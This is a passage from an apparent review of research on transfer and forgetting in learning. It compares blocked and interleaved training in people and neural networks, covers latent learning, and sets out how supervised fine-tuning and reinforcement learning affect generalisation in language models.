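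Brunmair and Richter describe evidence against the idea that interleaving helps because it spaces out the examples of each category. When researchers added pauses between examples, blocked learners gained nothing and interleaved learners did worse, presumably because the pauses made it harder to compare one example with the next.

Spacing out repeated study sessions helps people remember the material. In a newer meta-analysis of 22 reports from classrooms, Mawson and Kang found that spacing had a benefit of 0.54 standard deviations, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.31 to 0.77. Their result is about when students practise, and doesn't show that mixing topics helps.

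### Two rules for the same trees

In the studies of painters, learners had a single task, naming the artist. Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, studied what happens when the task alternates. About 200 people decided which trees to plant in two gardens. The trees varied in leafiness and branchiness. In one garden only leafiness determined whether a tree would grow, and in the other only branchiness did. Participants had to learn this from the rewards.

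Everyone had 200 training trials with each garden. One group did all 200 for one garden and then all 200 for the other. A second group switched gardens every 20 trials, a third switched every two trials, and a fourth saw the gardens in random order. The test used new trees, mixed the gardens at random and gave no feedback.

The people who had trained in two long blocks did best on the test, even though it should have suited those who had trained in random order. They scored about half a standard deviation higher than the random-order group, and 0.8 standard deviations higher than the group that had switched every two trials. They also did better on trials where the garden had just changed, despite having experienced only one such change in training.

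The errors suggest why. People who had trained in random order were more likely to use a single compromise rule in both gardens, roughly "plant trees that are leafy and branchy overall". If trees are spread evenly over both features, this rule is right for about three-quarters of them in either garden, without the learner having to consider which garden it is. People who had trained in long blocks tended to keep a separate rule for each garden. Kouvaris and colleagues' simulated gene networks also settled on a compromise when the goals switched very quickly, though the parallel with human learning is distant.

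Flesch and colleagues repeated the experiment with both rules rotated by 45°, so that each depended on a mixture of leafiness and branchiness that is hard to put into words. This time, the four groups scored about the same. People trained in long blocks still separated the two rules more accurately, but they made more random mistakes, which cancelled the advantage.

In another experiment, participants arranged pictures of the trees by similarity before they heard about the gardens. With the original rules, people whose arrangements already reflected leafiness and branchiness gained more from blocked training than other participants did. So the benefit depended on starting with a suitable representation.

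Flesch and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on the same problem, using pictures of the gardens with trees pasted onto them and a training signal that matched the people's rewards. Unlike the people, the networks did better with interleaved training, quickly mastering both gardens. When training was blocked, their accuracy on the old garden fell to chance after each switch.

The people and the networks learned a matched task, but the people had seen trees before. To give a network some comparable experience, the researchers first trained it to compress pictures of trees into two numbers and reconstruct the pictures from them, without any gardens or rewards. The two numbers came to represent leafiness and branchiness. A network that used this representation forgot less under blocked training, but it still forgot a good deal.

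Other work supports both halves of the contrast. *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas* reports a second human case, in which people read 200 short stories and repeatedly predicted what would happen next. The café where a story began determined which events tended to follow, but participants had to discover this themselves. Blocked training helped them learn. In contrast, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* reports that a network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with interleaving, whether or not the categories followed a simple rule.

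*Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* proposes two changes to a network that might explain the human pattern. The first makes the signal for the current garden "sluggish", so that it fades gradually after a switch. This hardly matters in long blocks, but when switches are frequent, the signals for the two gardens blur together, which makes the network more likely to learn a single rule for both. The second strengthens the connections between each garden's signal and the units that are active with it, which helps to keep the rules separate. The researchers chose these changes with human errors in mind, so the model shows one way that people could learn but doesn't establish that they learn this way.

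These results are consistent with those for painters. Learners studying painters had to notice small differences between categories, and seeing the categories side by side helps with that. In the garden task, they had to notice that one feature mattered for a long run of trees and the other didn't. Advice to "mix things up" is too general, because whether mixing helps depends on what the learner has to notice.

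### What people forget when tasks are similar

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) found in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* that many people do show the forgetting seen in networks, although the gardens might suggest otherwise. They tested 305 people and paired each with a simple two-layer network that received the same examples in the same order. This is the most closely matched comparison between people and networks in this area.

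Each participant learned where six imaginary plants grew on a ring in summer and in winter. They had to memorise the summer positions one by one, but each plant's winter position was always the same angle from its summer position, for example 120° clockwise. After 120 trials, six new plants replaced the old ones. For one group the angle stayed the same, for another it changed by 30°, and for a third it changed by 180°. After another 120 trials, the first six plants came back, and participants no longer received feedback on their winter answers.

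The networks transferred most when the angle stayed the same, almost as much when it changed by 30°, and least when it changed by 180°. But the 30° change caused more forgetting than the 180° change. When the first plants returned, the networks in the 30° group applied the new angle to them, while those in the 180° group went back to the old angle without difficulty.

The networks' internal activity explains this. After a 30° change, a network adjusted its existing representation, which was quick but overwrote the old rule. After a 180° change, it formed a second representation at right angles to the first and kept the old one.

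People showed the same pattern, but more weakly. The 30° group started the second task better than the 180° group, and was more likely to use the wrong angle when the first plants came back. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found that tasks with similar but not identical features interfered with each other, in people and in a network.

In the 30° group, however, 38 of the 80 people who had learned the second rule used it on the old plants, and 42 went back to the first rule. Holton and colleagues call the 38 *lumpers* and the 42 *splitters*, after Charles Darwin's remark about naturalists who merge species and those who divide them.

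They then compared the two groups with networks with small starting weights, which favour "rich" learning of new features, and networks with large ones, which favour "lazy" learning. In the table, a perfect answer has an accuracy of 1, and random guesses would average 0.5.

| | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in winter accuracy when new plants arrive | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
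| Winter accuracy for a plant that never had winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Summer accuracy in the first task | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Lumpers transferred the rule better, both to new plants and to the plant without feedback. Splitters were better at remembering individual positions and whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the experiment (90% correct, compared with 76% for lumpers). Because each group did better on different measures, it is unlikely that either was simply trying harder. The rich and lazy networks differed in the same directions.

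The learners in all four columns mastered both tasks, so their final training scores would not have shown the difference. Here, the people who generalised better also lost more of what they had learned before. But in Banyan, more varied tasks often improved both forward and backward transfer, so a learner doesn't always have to give up one for the other.

The lumpers may have remembered the first rule but thought it no longer applied. Nobody told the participants when the task changed or that the first rule still held. After 120 trials at 120°, someone who had just learned that winter positions were 90° away might reasonably have concluded that the angle had changed for every plant, and so used the new angle on the old plants too. The networks can't have reasoned this way, so the same answers may have different causes in people and networks.

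Holton and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They have no brain recordings from the participants, and the size of a network's starting weights has no direct biological counterpart. One session of about 35 minutes also can't show whether someone is a lumper in general or was one only that day.

### A new goal in a familiar place

Everyday goals often change while the surroundings stay the same, as when a shopper takes a new list to the usual supermarket. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) studied this with a game in which two successive choices determined how much people got of several features, whose values kept changing. The researchers then compared people's choices with those of four kinds of algorithm.

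An invented example shows how the algorithms differ. A forager can walk to a wood and bring back 10 baskets of mushrooms, to a shore for 10 baskets of mussels, or to a marsh for 7 baskets of each. She learns to go to the wood in weeks when only mushrooms sell, and to the shore in weeks when only mussels sell. Then one week both sell for £1 a basket.

- A *model-free* learner repeats whatever has paid well in the past. It has no means of working out what the new prices imply.
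- A *model-based* learner uses its knowledge of the area to work out the best plan from scratch, and goes to the marsh for £14.
- A learner that *reuses policies* asks what each of its old plans would earn at the new prices. The wood and the shore would each earn £10, so it picks one of them and misses the marsh.
- A learner that *approximates values across tasks* has learned how the value of each choice tends to change with prices, and extends that pattern to the new ones.

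The third method needs to know how much of each feature an old plan brings in. These expected amounts are called *successor features*, and the value of the plan is

value = Σ (expected amount of each feature × its current price)

Reusing old plans is often good enough. If mushrooms sell for £1 and mussels for £3, the forager earns £30 at the shore and only £28 at the marsh, so she loses nothing by considering only the places she already visits.

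Tomov and colleagues found, in three exploratory experiments and a large one with a preregistered analysis, that people's choices best matched the reuse of old policies. The published paper limits this finding to participants who learned the task, a condition missing from the summary of the 2019 preprint. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* describes policy reuse as a simpler but less flexible way to generalise than storing the full structure of an environment.

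This comparison tested people and algorithms on the same task, so it is stronger evidence than a general resemblance. But researchers specified how each algorithm would generalise, so the result doesn't show that a network trained on changing rewards would learn the same method on its own.

According to the theorems about agents with many goals, an agent that does well at enough of them must behave in a way that reveals a model of its environment. But the forager needs to know only the results of her few old plans. People may therefore cope fairly well with new goals using much less than a complete model, as long as those goals don't require plans they have never used.

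### Learning what isn't useful yet

In a week when berries sell, the forager can work out what the wood is worth only if she noticed the berries in weeks when nobody wanted them. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, which means learning something that isn't useful for the current task but may be useful later.

The idea of latent learning comes from experiments on rats by Blodgett in 1929 and Tolman in 1948. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) describe how rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored its food and water. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats hurried to whichever they needed, so they had learned where the food and water were before they had any reason to seek them.

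Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks usually lack this ability. Suppose a network trains on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and the question "Who did Plato teach?". Training makes the answer "Aristotle" more likely after that question. The same sentence also answers "Who taught Aristotle?", but if that question never appears in training, the weights are never adjusted to produce "Plato" after it. The network may have learned to reverse such sentences and still fail to answer, because it can reverse only a sentence that is in its input.

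In a test using invented facts about 1,000 entities, a transformer was trained on 20,000 facts in one direction and on the reverse of all but 200. It could recall the facts as it had learned them, and it could reverse a fact that appeared in its input. But when it had to rely on its weights, it got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right.

Another experiment used over 4,000 codes, each matching 40 symbols to others. For some codes, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in a message. The network could reproduce these definitions and use them when they were in its input, but it couldn't write a message with the unused pairs from memory. Like the orbit network, it had stored the information in a form that worked for one task but not another.

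A third experiment was more like the rat experiments. Agents learned to find objects in mazes that each contained 20 objects. In each maze, 15 of the objects served as goals during training, and the agent passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. When those five became goals, agents did much worse on them than on the other 15. This happened whether the agents were trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating the best routes. The agents trained by reinforcement also had to reconstruct everything they saw, so they can't have failed just because they ignored the unused objects.

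The rat experiment inspired this design, but the two differ because the agents were always pursuing a goal, while the rats explored without one. Lampinen and colleagues also didn't run their own tasks on animals or people. Their evidence that networks fail these tests is good, but the contrast with animals relies on older experiments of a different kind.

Networks can sometimes connect separate facts. If most birds in the training text have wings, a network may correctly answer that eagles do, even if the text never mentions eagles' wings. In one set of experiments, networks did fairly well on facts missing from the training text when they could infer the answer from such associations, and worse when the researchers reduced those associations.

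The researchers propose *episodic memory*, a store of particular experiences, as a remedy. Ritter and colleagues' learner used one to look up old answers for a familiar barcode. The researchers' version instead returned a whole earlier document or episode to the network's input, so the network could use it for a new purpose. This nearly solved the problem with reversals and codes. It also helped significantly in the mazes, but the agents still did much better on the goals they had trained on.

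The networks needed both the memory and training examples in which one part of a document helped with another. Without these examples, a network with the memory had access to the right document but hadn't learned how to use it. It got only about 12% of the missing reversals right, and about 6% on the equivalent test with codes.

The test also made remembering easy, because the program always supplied at least one relevant episode. A person trying to recall where they once saw a chemist's shop has to find that memory among thousands of others. Animals may rely on a similar kind of recall, but the evidence is mixed. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in episodic memory, impaired latent learning in some studies and not in others.

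A learner could instead prepare for other goals during training, for example by practising reversed facts or imagining routes to objects it hasn't been sent to. That avoids searching memory later, but someone has to guess which goals will matter. The forecaster who leaves a colleague a note about the chance of rain has the same problem if the colleague may later ask about the wind.

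## Language models trained on fixed answers or on rewards

Developers start from a *base model*, a language model that has only learned to predict text, and train it further on tasks such as mathematics or programming. They can give it answers to imitate or reward it for good answers of its own. Both methods can use the same questions, so researchers have compared them to see whether the kind of feedback affects transfer.

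### Two kinds of further training

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), or imitation, each question comes with a written answer. Training makes each token of that answer more likely, given the question and the tokens before it. The answer is the same every time the question comes up, and the model gets no credit for a different answer that is also correct.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them. One common method rates each answer against the others:

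rating = (the answer's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to a question, and the only right one gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer gets a rating of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every rating is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works only on questions the model already sometimes gets right.

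These answers are *on-policy*, meaning the current model wrote them. They change as the model changes, so even a fixed set of questions produces varied training data.

### Cards and street directions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared training on fixed answers with training on rewards, using a model with 11 billion weights. One task was to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24, and the other was to follow directions through city streets. Each task had a text version and a version with images.

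In the card game, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with turns such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rule. The researchers also changed the images between training and testing, from black cards to red ones and from routes in New York to routes in cities around the world.

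Both methods started from the same model, which had already been trained briefly by imitation, and used the same amount of computation. The table shows the percentage correct, counted per step for navigation with new commands.

| Change at test | Starting model | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
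| New commands, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New commands, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| New card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Imitation lowered every score and reinforcement learning raised them all, though the model trained with reinforcement learning still failed most card problems with new values. Its gain on those problems depended on letting it revise its answer after a message from the checker. The gain was 0.5 percentage points with one attempt per problem and 6 points with ten.

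Without the first stage of imitation, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses that the checker couldn't read, so it earned no useful reward. Too much imitation was also harmful. When Chu and colleagues began reinforcement learning from a heavily imitation-trained model, it kept applying the training rule and never recovered its performance on the new rule.

### Whether imitation has to memorise

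Lin, Sang and colleagues argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) that much of imitation's failure came from prompts that never varied. They used a similar card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Models trained on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right" failed completely when the prompt asked for numbers or letters instead.

The researchers then kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old commands. On Sokoban, success returned to 90% or more. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had always been the same during training. They had never needed to read it, just as agents trained on CoinRun had never needed to learn the coin's position.

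To fix this, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and stated the words' meanings in the prompt. Lake and Baroni had similarly changed the meanings of invented words between episodes. Lin and colleagues also tried adding a *chain of thought*, written reasoning steps before the answer. The table gives success rates for one of their two models, which trained on small grids with one box.

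| Training | Training puzzles | New command symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, answers only | 0.98 | 0 | 0.19 |
| With varied commands | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| With reasoning | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| With both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Training on varied commands helped models follow new commands but not solve harder puzzles, which also required reasoning. So each kind of variation or detail in the training data helped models handle a particular kind of novelty.

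This is convincing evidence that imitation doesn't have to fail, but it doesn't clearly show that imitation is better than reinforcement learning. The imitating models learned from reasoning examples produced by a model that the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so the imitation results relied on reinforcement learning too. The main comparison also didn't include reinforcement learning with varied commands, and the second model was a weak baseline because it reached only 0.43 on the training puzzles when trained by reward.

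The length of training matters too. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate 20,480 mathematical solutions with long chains of thought. After one pass through the data, a model with 14 billion weights improved a lot at mathematics but little or not at all at several other tasks. Over eight passes, its performance on programming, science and following instructions often fell at first, then recovered and ended above its starting level. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 44% to 63%.

 

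Repetition helped, even though practice had strengthened memorising in other experiments. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples led to a score of 60% on the science questions, compared with 47% for one pass through 20,000 examples. Copying worked reasoning from Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, raised the science score to 53%, while copying varied mathematical solutions without the reasoning raised it only to 48%. Ren and colleagues suggest that habits such as checking and backtracking transfer. Weaker models wrote longer answers without the same gains. Training on reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

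*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) points out that the comparison is also unequal because reinforcement learning uses many answers to each question, while imitation often gets one. When imitation was given as many answers as reinforcement learning had used, it generalised about equally well, but it did worse if those answers covered too few solution methods. Much of the advantage of rewards therefore seems to come from the variety of answers they produce, which a good enough collection of fixed answers can also provide.

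### Rewarding combinations of skills

Nobody knows exactly what the models in the card game and Sokoban experiments had learned beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by using 25 functions with meaningless names that change strings of letters. Suppose f removes repeated neighbouring letters and g adds a reversed copy of the string to its end. Then f turns "boot" into "bot", and g(f("boot")) is "bottob". Applying g first gives f(g("boot")) = "botob", so a model has to apply the functions in the right order.

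The 8-billion-weight model first learned each function separately. The researchers then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train copies of the model on single functions, on pairs, or on both. The test combined functions that were not used in the reinforcement learning.

Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on pairs stayed below 25% and was close to zero for longer chains. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 5% to about 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to about 15%. Rewarding single functions does not reinforce combining them, however varied the functions are.

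The skill weakened as more functions were chained together. One trained model got 64% of chains of two right, which would correspond to 80% accuracy per function if errors were independent. At that rate it would have got 51% of chains of three right, but it got 27%. Longer strings may explain part of the shortfall.

Imitation did much worse on the same pairs. The model repeatedly wrote answers and trained on the correct ones, but it reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. Because it trained on its own answers, a lack of on-policy data can't easily explain the failure. Reinforcement learning used the incorrect answers too and updated the model more often, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

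Yuan and colleagues then tested transfer to Countdown. A three-number problem, for example, is to make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basic arithmetic step solved about 17% of these problems. Further reward training on single string functions raised this to 20%, and including pairs of functions raised it to 35%, although no model had received rewards on Countdown. The training transferred a way of combining skills, but a model without the basic Countdown skill still failed completely.

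Other work also supports rewarding models for combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately rarely helped models solve problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

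*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems worked only if the model had already imitated some chains of two. Without those examples, the model didn't improve, even though it had the separate skills. The paper says this result is in tension with the string experiment. The difficulty of the training problems may explain the difference, because a model that never solves a long chain gets no useful reward, whereas the string model could already solve some pairs.

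Models that learn to combine skills can still do so unevenly. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and new forms of expression. The models learned balanced forms such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on forms such as a − (b × (c + d)), whose nested operations are on the right.

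### New abilities or better use of old ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. They use *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

In an invented example, a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average score with one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts at each problem, though, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

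The researchers found that in mathematics, programming and problems involving images, trained models led with one attempt, but base models caught up and overtook them as attempts increased. On one set of mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because for 24 of 25 very hard problems that the base model solved, at least one solution had correct reasoning.

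By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised its score regardless of how many attempts it was allowed. This is nearly the opposite of the slogan that imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises. A stronger teacher can supply methods that the learner would never have tried.

Yuan and colleagues reply that the base models could already solve the test problems well, given enough attempts, so they had little new to learn from rewards. On their short string problems, the trained model's lead also shrank with more attempts. But on chains of five functions, the lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

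The two findings are compatible because the same improvement can look like better use of an old ability on short problems and like a new ability on long ones. Suppose training raises the chance of handling each step correctly from 20% to 80%. On a two-step problem, the success rate rises from 4% to 64%, and the base model would still succeed within a few hundred attempts. On a five-step problem, the success rate rises from 0.03% to 33%, and the base model would have only a 28% chance of succeeding even once in 1,024 attempts.

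Yue and colleagues tested models and training methods available in early 2025, so their evidence doesn't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. They leave open whether more training or interaction over many turns would change their findings.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Further training can also damage what a model already knew. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities much better than imitation did when both reached similar performance on a new task. The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the base model's. They measured this by *KL divergence*, which in one form is

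KL = Σ (new probability) · ln(new probability / old probability)

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and both B and C are correct. Removing A and keeping the ratio of B to C gives B 0.75 and C 0.25. This distribution has a divergence of 0.92 from the original model, the lowest possible for a model that is always right. If the training data contain only answer C, imitation pushes C's probability towards 1 and the divergence towards 2.30.

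Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions closer to the original model because it starts from answers the model already gives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between divergence from the original model and forgetting (R² = 0.96).

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also traces the benefit to on-policy data. Imitating answers from the original model wasn't enough, but forgetting fell substantially when the researchers regenerated the answers on every pass, so imitation itself isn't the cause of forgetting.

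Forgetting may also explain part of the original contrast. Lin and colleagues' models followed new instructions well early in training and then lost that ability, so they had not simply failed to learn a general rule. However, staying close to the base model could make unfamiliar methods harder to find, as Yue and colleagues observed.

### More environments on the same budget

If variety matters, spreading the same amount of training over more environments should help. Several studies from 2026 tested this. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 20,000 programming problems of one type with 20,000 spread over four types. Training on the mixture gave better results on mathematics, which neither set contained.

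*CUA-Gym* (2026) trained agents to operate computers by imitating 3,000 recorded attempts. The agents performed modestly better when these attempts came from 80 environments instead of 10. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports larger gains from increasing the number of environments from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10.

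Adding training environments can also make agents less successful in unfamiliar ones. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), agents that worked with images and text did not improve steadily as environments were added under a fixed training budget. The fixed budget left less practice for each environment, so another test used 256 examples per environment. Success on unfamiliar environments peaked at 36% with 60 environments and fell to 24% with 160, even though the total amount of training was larger. As in Banyan, less practice per environment can't be the whole explanation. Choosing the environments carefully worked better than using all of them.

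### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to measuring whether models can handle tasks unlike those in training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as a collection of new interactive environments that are easy for people. A player must explore to discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so a model can lose points even on levels it completes.

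When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. If a later model scored much higher, researchers could not tell why from the score alone. The model might differ from earlier ones in size, training text, further training and the amount of computation it uses while playing, and its developers might have trained it on similar games. To isolate the effect of varied training, researchers would have to train some copies of one model on few environments and others on many, with equal computation, and test them all the same way.
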